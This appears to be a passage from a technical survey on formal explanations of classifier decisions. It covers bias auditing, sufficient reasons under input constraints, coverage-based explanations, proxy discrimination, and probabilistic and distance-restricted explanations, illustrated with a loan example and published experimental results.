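*ReasonX* (2026) presents a tool that answers questions about decision trees by solving systems of linear constraints. The tool can check whether a change to age, sex or race alone can alter a decision, and the paper treats a positive answer as prima facie evidence that calls for further investigation. Sometimes the tree only approximates another model, such as one built with XGBoost (a method that combines many trees). In that case, a change that alters the tree's decision may not alter the original model's decision. To estimate how far its answers carry over, the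 tool samples points (10,000 by default) from the region it has found and reports the share that the original model puts in the predicted class.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) presents a simpler test. It resets all of a candidate's protected features, and close proxies for them, to the values of the advantaged group, scores the candidate again and flags the decision if the outcome changes. Barach tried the test on the Adult dataset of census records, treating an income above $50,000 as advancing in a hiring process. The reset changed 8.0% of decisions. Only 0.90% of all decisions changed from rejection to advancement, so in most of the changed cases the person's original values had helped them.

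If the reset changes only protected features, every flagged decision is biased, but the test can miss other biased decisions because it uses only one combination of values. Suppose the bank's auditor resets G to 1. The 12 refusals change, so the auditor flags them. Ana already has a guarantor, so the reset doesn't change her application and the auditor misses her biased approval. To find every biased decision, the auditor would have to try every combination of protected values or search for a sufficient reason that contains no protected features.

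Barach also tested a score based on the share of a decision's total feature attributions that came from protected features. This score was worse than chance at finding the decisions that the reset changed, reaching 0.265 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The size of the change in the candidate's score reached 0.963, but this is less impressive than it looks, because that size is calculated from the same two scores that determine whether the decision changes. The 0.265 result is more informative. Protected features may account for much of a candidate's score without changing the outcome if the candidate is far from the threshold, and a small contribution can change the outcome if the candidate is close to the threshold.

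### What this notion of bias leaves out

The definition compares each person only with altered versions of the same person, so it does not measure how groups fare. American regulators, by contrast, use a four-fifths rule, under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual audits of automated hiring tools to report selection rates and the ratios between them.

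Passing one kind of test does not imply passing the other. If half of men and half of women have high incomes, a lender that approves only high-income men and low-income women has equal approval rates, but every decision is biased with respect to gender. A lender that looks only at income makes no biased decisions, even if women earn less and it approves far fewer of them. Barach's results show the second pattern. Correcting the flagged decisions brought the selection rates closer together but did not make them equal, because education, working hours and the other features that counted as merit were correlated with the protected ones.

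The definition also does not account for justified differences. Sonna and colleagues point out that some dependence on gender may reflect real differences in mental health, such as postpartum depression, and that someone has to separate helpful personalisation from harmful discrimination. Their count of 393 biased predictions does not make this distinction. Gender was decisive in those predictions, but clinicians and ethicists would have to judge whether it should have been.

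The result also depends on which features count as protected. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, object that Darwiche and Hirth's theorems detect explicit reliance on a protected feature but miss influence through proxies, unprotected features that reveal its value. One remedy is to protect more features, but Cooper and Bousdira warn against adding every feature with some logical link to a protected one. If gender is protected, it seems natural to protect "on maternity leave" as well, but the fact that only employed people can be on maternity leave is no reason to protect "in employment". They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which, and protecting every feature that gender influences directly or indirectly. This may still protect too many features, since practitioners accept some of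 those influences as non-discriminatory, and Cooper and Bousdira leave that judgement to experts in each field.

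## How constraints on the inputs change which features matter

The definitions so far let every feature vary freely, so a sufficient reason has to guarantee the decision even for combinations of values that never occur. A constraint limits which combinations can occur. In one example from *Coverage-based explanations for classifiers* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2022), nobody has worked for more years than they have lived. In another, everyone with a computer science degree has studied programming. Other constraints come from the way a program encodes its data. If it replaces the month of birth with 12 yes/no features, exactly one is yes, so only 12 of the 4,096 combinations can occur.

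### Classifiers that are undefined on impossible inputs

Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, treat a classifier as a partial function, which has no value on inputs that violate the constraint. They require that the reasons for a decision should not depend on what the classifier would return for an input that cannot occur. Write γ for the constraint. A set S of features is then sufficient for the decision on a possible instance v if

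for every x ∈ F that satisfies γ: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

A constrained sufficient reason is a minimal set of this kind. A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, so the deletion algorithm works as before. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that the hitting-set duality with contrastive explanations also still holds.

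Suppose every home owner has a high income. This rules out eight of the 32 applicants in the loan example. Ben's reason {I, H} shrinks to {H}, because every applicant who owns a home now has a high income. His other reason, {G}, stays the same. Income therefore becomes irrelevant to his approval, although the loan tree tests it on every application.

Existing programs for finding sufficient reasons expect a function that is defined everywhere. Gorji and Rubin prove that one can give them the formula γ → f, where f is the approval rule and the arrow means "if … then". This formula is true of everyone the bank approves and also of every impossible applicant. An impossible applicant can therefore never be a counterexample to a reason for approval. In the loan example γ is ¬H ∨ I, and the formula becomes

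(H ∧ ¬I) ∨ G ∨ (I ∧ H), which simplifies to G ∨ H.

For refusals, one uses γ → ¬f.

It may seem more natural to use γ ∧ f, which treats impossible applicants as refused. But then every impossible applicant is a potential counterexample, so a reason has to guarantee that the applicant is possible as well as that the bank approves. The two formulas give opposite answers about income:

| Applicant | Reasons without the constraint | Reasons from γ → f | Reasons from γ ∧ f |
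|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | {G} | {G} | {G, I}, {G, H} |
| Ben | {G}, {I, H} | {G}, {H} | {G, I}, {I, H} |

Ben's income is necessary for his approval under γ ∧ f but irrelevant under γ → f. Ana's guarantor is enough to decide her case, but γ ∧ f adds a second condition only to rule out a home owner with a low income.

### Why the shortest reason never gets longer

If fixing a set of features guarantees the decision for all inputs, it also guarantees the decision for the inputs a constraint allows. Every ordinary sufficient reason therefore contains a sufficient reason under the constraint, so the constraint cannot make the shortest reason longer. A constraint can also create new reasons that are not contained in any old one, and these may be long.

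Gorji and Rubin tested their method on data from a trial of corticosteroids for head injuries. They trained a decision tree on eleven clinical variables, using 6,945 cases with no missing values, and the tree classified about 76% of the test cases correctly. They encoded the categorical variables as 25 yes/no features, with the constraint that each variable has exactly one value.

For one patient, the path through the tree has five conditions. Without the constraint, the only sufficient reason has four: the patient is not in age group 6, is not in age group 7, has a motor response in category 5 and has pupils in category 1. With the constraint, "age group 1" can replace the two negative conditions on age, leaving three conditions. The formula γ ∧ f instead gives a reason with a condition on each of the 25 encoded features.

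They also compared the lengths of the shortest reasons, leaving out inputs that had a reason with one or two conditions:

| Conditions in the shortest reason | Ignoring the constraint | Using the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 56% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% |
| 5 | 44% | 7% |

This comparison covers 5,440 of 109,120 inputs, or about 5%, so it does not show how much the constraint shortens a typical reason.

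A further experiment used finished games of noughts and crosses. A decision tree predicted whether X, who moves first, had three in a row, with 93% accuracy on the test set. In one game, X filled the top row while O held the two bottom corners. The tree's prediction that X had won has eight sufficient reasons if the constraints are ignored. Four of them become redundant under the constraint that a square cannot hold both marks, because a single shorter reason covers them.

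When Gorji and Rubin added the rule that players take turns, a stranger reason appeared: the centre, middle-right and bottom-middle squares are empty, and O is in the bottom-right corner. In a finished game, this implies that X has won. Every line through that corner includes one of the empty squares, so O would need three marks elsewhere to win, making four in total. X would then have at least four marks too, but only six squares are available. The game can't be a draw either, because some squares are still empty. Yet the reason includes none of the squares in X's winning line.

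### Unused features that become relevant

Now suppose the bank gives a blue form to every applicant with a guarantor and a white form to everyone else. This rule eliminates half of the 32 possible applicants, and form colour now shows whether an applicant has a guarantor. Ana has a blue form, so she must have a guarantor, and the bank must approve her. {C} is therefore a sufficient reason for her approval, as is {G}, even though the loan tree never tests form colour.

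Her guarantor is also no longer necessary, because no possible applicant differs from Ana only in having no guarantor. A refusal now requires changing both the guarantor and the form, so her contrastive explanation grows from {G} to {G, C}. Yu and colleagues prove that every contrastive explanation under a constraint contains an ordinary one, so a constraint can make contrastive explanations longer but never shorter.

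Without constraints, a feature that is relevant to some decision is also useful. The proof changes one feature of an input, and under a constraint the changed input may be impossible, so the theorem can fail. Form colour is one counterexample, and income is another if every home owner has a high income. The approval rule then reduces to G ∨ H on all possible inputs, so changing income alone never changes the decision. Yet {G, I} is a sufficient reason for refusing an applicant with no guarantor, a low income and no home, because a low income implies that the applicant has no home. Income is therefore relevant to this refusal, although it is irrelevant to Ben's approval.

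A constraint can turn a disadvantage into a reason for approval. Yu and colleagues describe a classifier that returns 1 if at least two of three features are 1, with the constraint that whenever the third feature is 0, the other two are 1. A 0 on the third feature therefore guarantees an output of 1. Likewise, if everyone without a home had a guarantor, Ana's lack of a home would be a sufficient reason for her approval, even though owning a home can never hurt an applicant under the bank's rule.

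### Coverage-based explanations

In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024; conference version 2023) call such reasons superfluous or redundant and propose a way to remove them. The coverage of a set of features is the collection of possible inputs that share the instance's values on those features. A coverage-based explanation is a sufficient set for which no other sufficient set covers all the same inputs and more.

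If everyone without a home has a guarantor, "has a guarantor" covers all the applicants without a home and some home owners too. {G} therefore strictly subsumes {H}, and the odd reason for Ana's approval disappears. Similarly, if every home owner has a high income, {G, H} subsumes {G, I} as a reason for refusal, and income then appears in no minimal coverage-based explanation of any decision.

Cooper and Amgoud also show that there can be exponentially many superfluous reasons. For example, a classifier might return the value of its 21st feature, where the constraints make that feature 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are 1. For an input with every value equal to 1, any ten of those 20 features form a constrained sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 reasons that consist entirely of features the model does not use. The 21st feature alone covers every input that these reasons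 cover, so it is the only coverage-based explanation that is also minimal.

Minimality must be a separate requirement here, because a set may include an unnecessary feature without covering fewer inputs. Two minimal sets may also cover the same inputs. A program picks one set from each group of minimal sets with equal coverage, and that set is called a preferred coverage-based explanation.

Cooper and Amgoud compare the definitions by seven properties. All the versions in the table below satisfy four of them: every decision has an explanation, no explanation is empty, none contains a surplus feature, and none violates the constraints. They differ on the other three:

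- Coherence means that no possible input matches the explanations of two different decisions.
- Independence means that no explanation of a decision strictly subsumes another.
- Non-equivalence means that no two explanations of a decision have the same coverage.

| Type of explanation | Coherence | Independence | Non-equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sufficient reason | yes | no | yes |
| Constrained sufficient reason | yes | no | no |
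| Minimal coverage-based | yes | yes | no |
| Preferred coverage-based | yes | yes | yes |
| Sufficient reason checked only on a dataset | no | no | no |

Preferred explanations have all the properties, but they do not solve the problem of Ana's form. Since form colour always matches the guarantor, {C} and {G} cover the same applicants, and the definition gives no reason to prefer {G}. A program could therefore give Ana's blue form as the whole reason for the decision and leave out her guarantor.

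Coverage also conflicts with brevity. In the head-injury example, the reason with three conditions applies only to patients in age group 1, while the one with four applies to age groups 1 to 5. The longer reason strictly subsumes the shorter, so a coverage-based method would discard the shorter one, which the constraint had made possible. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, considered requiring maximal coverage but decided against it because of this conflict.

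Coverage-based explanations are also harder to compute. A solver confirms that a set is sufficient by showing that no possible input is a counterexample. To confirm that the set is also coverage-based, the solver must rule out every rival set by finding, for each one, an input that shows what is wrong with it. Testing sufficiency is coNP-complete, while testing whether a sufficient set is coverage-based is Π₂ᴾ-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. With *n* features, finding one coverage-based explanation takes at most *n* of these harder tests.

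Checking the condition only on a dataset takes less computation. The time needed to find a reason then grows in proportion to the number of rows and the square of the number of features, and the method works even if nobody can inspect the model. In their 2022 slides, Cooper and Amgoud describe this as "assuming (wrongly)" that only the inputs in the dataset are possible. The resulting explanations can be incoherent. In their example, a mouse is a mammal because it milks its young, and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. If the dataset contains no platypus, both explanations pass the check, although a platypus matches both.

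### Describing the model or describing its decisions

Every applicant with a blue form gets the loan, so Ana's blue form guarantees her approval, even though the bank's model never uses the form's colour. People who want an explanation to describe the model will reject {C} as a reason for her approval, but those who want it to describe the model's behaviour on the inputs it meets have no grounds for rejecting it.

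One reason to consider only realistic inputs is that a model's outputs on other inputs may not interest anyone. If no home owner has a low income, Ben would gain little from hearing that his home guarantees approval only in combination with a high income. Following earlier work, *Hard to Explain* (2024) calls explanations that ignore the distribution of inputs "socially misaligned", meaning that they give users biased and unhelpful information. It includes sufficient explanations, contrastive explanations and Shapley values among these. Shapley values come in rival versions for the same reason.

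The argument for describing the model alone is that the constraint can stop holding. If the bank runs out of white forms and gives everyone a blue one, {C} no longer guarantees the decision, but {G} still does. The model has not changed, so a reason that fails at that point depended on the constraint as well as the model.

Constraints can also hide which feature a classifier uses. A second bank could use the rule C ∨ (I ∧ H), which depends on the colour of the form and ignores guarantors. As long as the two features match, both banks make the same decisions about every possible applicant. Gorji and Rubin's definition depends only on these decisions, so Ana has the same reasons at both banks. Coverage doesn't distinguish the banks either, since it also depends only on possible inputs. Finding out which bank uses the colour requires looking inside the models or running them on applicants who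 cannot exist.

Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, measure how much inputs influence a system's outputs by changing an input's value and observing the effect on the outcome. Changing only the form's colour never changes the loan model's output, so form colour has no influence on it. At the second bank, the same change can turn Ana's approval into a refusal. The test distinguishes the banks because it runs their models on impossible applicants, such as a person with a white form and a guarantor.

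A constrained reason is best understood as a conditional statement: {C} guarantees Ana's approval if blue forms go only to applicants with a guarantor. Once the condition is stated, the two sides agree on the facts and disagree only about whether an explanation can leave the condition out. Leaving it out is safe only if the reader already accepts it.

### Proxies

An unused feature is harder to dismiss if it is protected. Cooper and Bousdira describe an adoption agency that knows whether a child is the same race as each of two prospective parents, and whether the parents are the same race as each other. Only the last feature is protected. The agency approves if the child is the same race as both parents. This rule does not mention whether the parents' races match, but it excludes every mixed-race couple. For such a couple, "the parents are of different races" is a sufficient reason for the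 refusal, even in the coverage-based sense, but a description of the model alone would omit it.

Sometimes every coverage-based explanation contains the protected feature. In another example, a company lets employees work from home if they have recently taken parental leave, before or after the birth, unless they are part-time and took both kinds. The rule does not mention gender, but women who give birth must take both kinds of leave, and part-time men cannot take both. A part-time woman who took both is refused permission, and this decision has two constrained sufficient reasons: "part-time, leave before, leave after" and "female, part-time". The second covers more people, because part-time women who took no leave are also refused, so it is the only coverage-based explanation. It shows that no part-time woman can work from home.

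The usual test for a biased decision is to change the protected features and run the model again. It detects no bias here. A part-time man with both kinds of leave cannot exist, so there is no one to compare the woman with. Cooper and Bousdira prove that this problem arises only when constraints link protected features to unprotected ones. Without such links, a classifier passes the test on every possible input if and only if no coverage-based explanation of any decision contains a protected feature.

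Deleting a protected feature from a model therefore does not delete the information that feature carries. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) studies this with the example of a bank that decides loans by zip code and serves four zip codes, two predominantly white and two predominantly black. The bank is using zip code in place of race if it lends only in the two white zip codes, but not if it lends in one white and one black zip code, even though an applicant's zip code still indicates race.

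Coverage-based explanations separate these two cases, at least when we simplify the example so that zip code determines race exactly. If the bank lends in both white zip codes, an approved applicant's zip code and race are each a sufficient reason for the approval. Race covers both zip codes, so it strictly subsumes the applicant's own zip code and is the only coverage-based explanation. If the bank lends in one white and one black zip code, race does not determine the decision, and zip code is the only sufficient reason.

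Datta and colleagues reach the same conclusions by examining the steps of the program. They say a program makes proxy use of a protected feature if some intermediate result is strongly associated with that feature and also influences the output. The intermediate result and the feature must each predict the other. When the protected feature is race, "lives in a white zip code" meets this condition, but "lives in one of these two zip codes, one white and one black" does not. If predicting race from the inputs were enough, almost any model with many features would count as using a proxy.

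Datta and colleagues insist on examining the inside of the program because a bank can hide its use of a proxy. In one of their examples, a bank lends in white zip codes and also offers loans to people who have shown little interest and would probably decline. The outcomes then show no association with race, but the program still computes a proxy for race and uses it. They prove that no definition based only on a program's input-output behaviour can satisfy a set of natural requirements for proxy use. This is a stronger obstacle than the one posed by the two banks, which at least behave differently on impossible applicants.

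Their method also handles imperfect associations, which a logical constraint cannot express. If 95% of the people in a zip code are white, every combination of race and zip code is still possible, so race does not become a constrained sufficient reason. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper, grades proxies from 0 to 1 by the strength of the association. It also describes an algorithm that removes an unacceptable proxy use from a model while limiting the loss of accuracy. The analysis found more proxy uses than a simpler procedure that deletes every feature associated with the protected one.

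Neither approach determines whether a proxy is acceptable. Datta and colleagues leave this to what they call a normative judgement oracle, in practice a person who knows the law and the setting. American law, for example, excuses some uses of proxies as business necessities, and does not treat voluntary attributes such as hairstyle as proxies even when they correlate strongly with race.

### Constraints learned from data

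Some constraints are certain, such as those created by an encoding. The rest have to come from someone who knows the subject or be extracted from data. Yu and colleagues extract them from data with a program that tries to predict each feature from the others. A solver lists short if-then rules that have no exceptions in the training data, such as "if relationship is husband, then status is married". They applied this to 24 public datasets, some in several versions, and explained the predictions of three kinds of model.

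The rules shortened the reasons considerably. The figures below are average sizes of the smallest explanations on two of the datasets, before and after applying the rules:

| Dataset | Model | Sufficient reason | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | decision list | 7.46 → 3.65 | 1.00 → 1.60 |
| Adult (census records) | neural network | 7.51 → 3.00 | 1.40 → 2.15 |
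| Lending | decision list | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.00 → 1.41 |
| Lending | boosted trees | 1.99 → 1.80 | 1.00 → 2.04 |

The contrastive explanations grew, which suggests that many of the single changes that had seemed to alter a prediction led to combinations absent from the data. Anchor, a heuristic program that explains a prediction by a set of conditions, also fared better under the rules. For decision lists, 24% of its explanations guaranteed the prediction over all inputs, but 74% did so over the inputs that satisfied the rules.

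All these gains assume that the rules are true, but a rule without exceptions in the training data may have exceptions elsewhere. On held-out data, the average rule was right about 99% of the time, and the program found about 2,100 rules per dataset. If both averages applied to a single dataset, a new case would break nearly 20 rules on average, and breaking even one makes a case count as impossible. The violations may be concentrated in a few unusual cases, and the explanations would then give no guarantee for those cases.

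Yu and colleagues' worked example shows the danger of relying on a rule because it holds in the data. In a table of six people, the only man outside a family is separated, so the rule "men outside a family are separated" has no exceptions there. This rule allows marital status to be dropped from a reason for predicting a low income, leaving only relationship and sex. But a married man who lives apart from his family breaks the rule, and the model predicts a high income for him.

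Leaving out a true constraint is less harmful to sufficient reasons than adding a false one. If the bank doesn't know that every home owner has a high income, it gives Ben the reason {I, H}, which is longer than necessary but true. If the constraint is false but the bank believes it, it gives him {H}, which doesn't guarantee the decision for a home owner with a low income and no guarantor. For contrastive explanations, leaving out a true constraint is the more harmful error. It can lead the bank to suggest a change that nobody could make, while a false constraint can only make it overlook a smaller change that would have worked. Either error can make a claim of irrelevance wrong, because a constraint can remove a feature from the sufficient reasons, as with Ben's income, or add one, as with Ana's form colour.

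As a partial safeguard, Yu and colleagues' program takes each reason it finds and drops the rules one at a time, checking whether the reason still holds, until only the rules it depends on remain. The bank could then tell Ben that owning a home was enough, given the rule that every home owner has a high income, and anyone who knows of an exception could challenge the explanation.

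## Sufficiency with high probability or close to the input

Even after constraints remove the impossible inputs, a sufficient reason must hold for every input that remains, so a single rare input can make it include an extra feature. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an extreme example with 1,000 yes/no features. The classifier adds 1,000 points if the first feature is 1 and one point for each other feature that is 1, and it returns 1 if the total is at least 1,250. When every feature is 1, each sufficient reason consists of the first feature and 250 of the others. Those 250 are needed only to rule out inputs in which at least 750 of the other 999 features are 0. If only the first feature is fixed and a fair coin toss sets each of the others, the classifier still returns 1 with a probability above 0.999999.

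A list of 251 features explains little to a person. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller for a limit of about nine features, and in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) call size arguably the most visible drawback of strict reasons. The problem is worst for neural networks that classify images. Their features are hundreds or thousands of pixels, and nearly every combination of pixel values looks like noise. A single such combination that changes the network's classification can force a pixel into the reason for an ordinary photograph. Researchers have therefore tried tolerating a small share of exceptions, or counting only the exceptions close to the input.

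### Tolerating a share of exceptions

Let x be a random input and δ a threshold between 0 and 1. A set S of features is δ-sufficient for the decision on an instance v if

Pr(κ(x) = κ(v) | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S) ≥ δ.

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call such a set "δ-relevant", which is a different notion from that of a relevant feature. They assume that the features are independent and that each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and most later papers do the same. For the loan classifier, this means tossing a fair coin for every feature outside S. Ana's approval then has these probabilities:

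| Features fixed at Ana's values | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| none | 0.625 |
| I = 1 | 0.75 |
| H = 0 | 0.5 |
| I = 1, H = 0 | 0.5 |
| G = 1 | 1 |

Fixing Ana's high income raises the probability from 0.625 to 0.75. Fixing her lack of a home as well lowers it to 0.5, because without a home a high income doesn't help and only a guarantor can secure the loan. So {I} is 0.7-sufficient but {I, H} is not, which shows that probabilistic sufficiency, unlike strict sufficiency, is not monotone.

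At δ = 0.7, {I} is also minimal, since the empty set reaches only 0.625. Ana's income alone is therefore a minimal probabilistic reason for her approval, although it is irrelevant in the strict sense. This reason leaves out her guarantor, the only strictly necessary feature. The bank could truthfully tell her that 75% of applicants with a high income get the loan, but only half of those who, like Ana, also have no home get it.

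Whoever sets the threshold δ can decide whether income counts as a reason. For any δ up to 0.625, the only minimal set is the empty one, because the bank approves that share of applicants anyway. Between 0.625 and 0.75, the minimal sets are {I} and {G}, and above 0.75 only {G} is minimal.

The assumed distribution matters just as much. If the coin tosses are independent, form colour never appears in a minimal set, because fixing it doesn't change the probability. But suppose the colour matches the guarantor in nine cases out of ten, so that 90% of applicants with a blue form have a guarantor. Fixing C = 1 then gives approval a probability of 0.925, so {C} is a reason at δ = 0.9.

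### Locally minimal, subset-minimal and smallest sets

The deletion algorithm relies on monotonicity. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues show in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that it can fail when the reasons sought are probabilistic. Their example is equivalent to a classifier that returns 1 unless exactly two of its three features are 1. For the input where all three are 1, the probability that the classifier still returns 1 is 0.625 with no features fixed, 0.5 with any one or two fixed, and 1 with all three fixed. At δ = 0.6, removing any single feature from the full set makes it insufficient, so the algorithm keeps all three features even though the empty set is sufficient.

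Three notions of minimality therefore need separate names. A δ-sufficient set is

- locally minimal if it stops being δ-sufficient when any one feature is removed,
- subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets is δ-sufficient,
- smallest if no δ-sufficient set has fewer features.

Every smallest set is subset-minimal, and every subset-minimal set is locally minimal. For strict reasons, local minimality and subset-minimality coincide. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a decision tree for which {1, 2} is subset-minimal at δ = 0.7 but not smallest, because {3} also reaches 0.7. The deletion algorithm returns {1, 2} if it tries to drop feature 3 first.

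A single pass may not even produce a locally minimal set. Suppose the algorithm runs on Ana's approval with δ = 0.6 and tries dropping the guarantor first. Her other values alone give a probability of 0.5, so the algorithm keeps the guarantor. It then drops everything else and ends with {G}. The guarantor could now be dropped too, because the empty set gives a probability of 0.625. The deletion algorithm in the 2023 paper by Izza and colleagues makes one pass, so its output can have this defect. Repeating the pass until nothing more can be dropped would fix this.

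Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal δ-sufficient set for every decision tree and every δ. The strict version of the task can be solved in polynomial time for trees. They also show that the δ version can be solved in polynomial time for trees in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0, such as the loan tree. For Ana, we can drop home ownership first, because fixing it at 0 cannot raise the probability of approval. Her remaining values are all 1, so fixing more of them never lowers the probability, and the deletion algorithm works as usual.

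A locally minimal set need not be subset-minimal, but in experiments with decision trees it usually is. The 2023 paper cites earlier results in which 99.8% of the locally minimal sets were subset-minimal.

### How much shorter the reasons become

The 2023 paper compares strict reasons with probabilistic ones for random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees, and for binarised neural networks, whose internal signals take only two values. The threshold was 0.95 for the forests and 0.99 for the networks. Some of the average sizes and times were:

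| Data | Model | Strict size | Probabilistic size | Strict time | Probabilistic time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | random forest | 21.5 | 2.9 | 0.06 s | 6.6 s |
| German | random forest | 12.3 | 3.2 | 0.36 s | 5.4 s |
| Lending | random forest | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.10 s | 0.15 s |
| Parity | random forest | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.23 s | 0.38 s |
| Digits 0 and 8 | binarised network | 28.8 | 10.1 | 0.51 s | 345 s |
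| Digits 2 and 6 | binarised network | 18.6 | 12.0 | 0.47 s | 28 s |

The gain is small on parity data because the class depends on whether a count is odd or even, so leaving out one feature that enters the count makes both classes equally likely. Eleven of the 100 runs on the digits 0 and 8 reached the time limit.

The 0.99 for the digits is a share of all the images that agree with the original on the ten fixed pixels, with every combination of the other pixels counted equally. Almost all of those images are noise, so the network could misclassify many real digits that contain the same ten pixels without affecting the figure.

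Wäldchen and colleagues trace the difficulty of finding the smallest δ-sufficient set to two tasks, searching through the possible sets and computing the probability for each. Sampling makes the second task manageable. By a standard bound, about 18,400 random inputs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many features there are. The search remains hard, even when an approximate answer is enough. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of *d*^(1−α) of the smallest size, where *d* is the number of features and α is any positive constant. For small α, this guarantee is barely stronger than the one obtained by listing every feature.

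This result does not apply to linear classifiers, such as the perceptron, if one allows δ a small margin of error. The algorithm of Subercaseaux and colleagues scores each feature by its weight, positive if the feature's value supports the decision and negative if it opposes it. It then adds features in descending order of score until the estimated probability is high enough. In the loan perceptron, 2G + I + H ≥ 2, Ana's guarantor has a score of 2, her income 1 and her lack of a home −1. The algorithm therefore chooses {G} at δ = 0.7 and never {I}, although both sets have one feature.

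*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) replaces subsets with explanations that fix a weighted sum of the features instead of their individual values. The hardness results and efficient algorithms for subsets do not automatically apply to these explanations.

### One decision or the average over all decisions

The guarantee is monotone again when it is averaged over all inputs. *Unifying Formal Explanations* defines a set S as globally δ-sufficient if its local probability, averaged over random instances, is at least δ. In the loan example, this average is the chance that two random applicants with the same values on S receive the same decision. It is 0.53 when S is empty, 0.56 for {I}, 0.63 for {I, H} and 0.81 for {G}.

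Adding H to {I} lowered the probability for Ana, but here it raises the average. Fixing another feature splits each group of similar applicants into smaller groups. Some of these may be less predictable than the original group, as Ana's is, but their average predictability cannot be lower.

The paper proves that this difference separates easy problems from hard ones:

| Task | One decision | Average over all inputs |
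|---|---|---|
| Subset-minimal sufficient set for a decision tree, independent features | no polynomial-time algorithm | polynomial time |
| Subset-minimal sufficient set for a neural network or tree ensemble, probabilities taken from a dataset | no polynomial-time algorithm | polynomial time |
| Smallest sufficient set for a neural network or tree ensemble, fixed dataset | no approximation within any bound | approximation within a constant factor, if features are independent |

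The negative results assume that P ≠ NP. Similar results hold for contrastive explanations.

The strict global set is unique, but some functions have exponentially many subset-minimal probabilistic ones. The efficient algorithms also don't help an individual applicant, because a global set is the same for everyone. At δ = 0.8, {G} is globally sufficient for the loan classifier, and this answer is the same for Ana, for Ben and for an applicant whom the bank approved without a guarantor.

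### Exceptions close to the input

The alternative is to require a guarantee without exceptions, but only near the instance. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* calls S a distance-restricted explanation within radius ε if S is minimal and

for every x ∈ F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, then κ(x) = κ(v).

The distance ‖x − v‖ can be the number of features that differ, the largest change in any one feature, or another standard measure. At a fixed radius, monotonicity and the hitting-set duality still hold.

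Suppose distance is the number of features that differ. At radius 1, no change to Ben's application leads to a refusal, so the empty set is sufficient and none of his features is relevant. At radius 2, losing both his guarantor and his income leads to a refusal, and his sufficient reasons are again {G} and {I, H}. Ana's guarantor is already necessary at radius 1.

An example from the paper, with numerical features, shows the same dependence. The classifier returns 1 if x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃. The instance is (1, 1, 1), and distance is the sum of the changes to the three features:

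| Radius | Explanation | Irrelevant within the radius |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | empty set | x₁, x₂, x₃ |
| above 0.5, up to 2 | {x₁} | x₂, x₃ |
| above 2 | {x₁, x₂, x₃} | none |

A larger radius can also make a relevant feature irrelevant. Take two features between 0 and 1, the instance (1, 1), and a classifier that returns 1 except at the points (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). If each feature can change by at most 0.5, the result changes only when both features do, so both are relevant. If each can change by up to 1, changing the first alone is enough, and the second becomes irrelevant. A pixel that is irrelevant within one radius may therefore be relevant within a larger or smaller one.

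This definition is practical because existing tools can check whether a set of features satisfies it. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that a model classifies differently, and tools called verifiers either find one within a given radius or prove that none exists. Running a verifier with the features in S held fixed tests whether S is sufficient. The deletion algorithm needs at most one such run per feature.

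### Sizes and times for neural networks

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of exact checks by removing pixels in batches. Two pixels may each be safe to free alone but not together, as with Ben's guarantor and income. For each rival class, the method computes a linear upper bound on how far the rival's score can exceed the predicted one, and from this bound the most that each pixel could contribute. If the bounds keep every rival's score below the predicted one even when all the pixels in a batch contribute their maximum, the method removes the whole batch. With fewer pixels left to test, it recomputes tighter bounds and repeats. An exact program, VeriX+, then removes any remaining surplus pixels.

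They tested the method on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and on German traffic signs. Each pixel could change by up to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs, or 5% and 1% of the brightness range on the usual scale. The averages leave out images for which no pixel had to be fixed:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
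| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

The paper describes its explanations as consistently smaller, but the fully connected network for signs is an exception. The fast stage can be useful on its own. For the convolutional network for signs, it found a sufficient set of 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds. Boumazouza and colleagues also applied FAME to a small residual network for CIFAR-10 images and believe theirs are the first formal explanations for that architecture.

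The explanations are still long. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an explanation with 114 to 224 pixels includes between 15% and 29% of the image, even though the guarantee covers only slight changes in brightness. Restricting the distance makes the checks feasible, but the explanations remain far longer than nine features.

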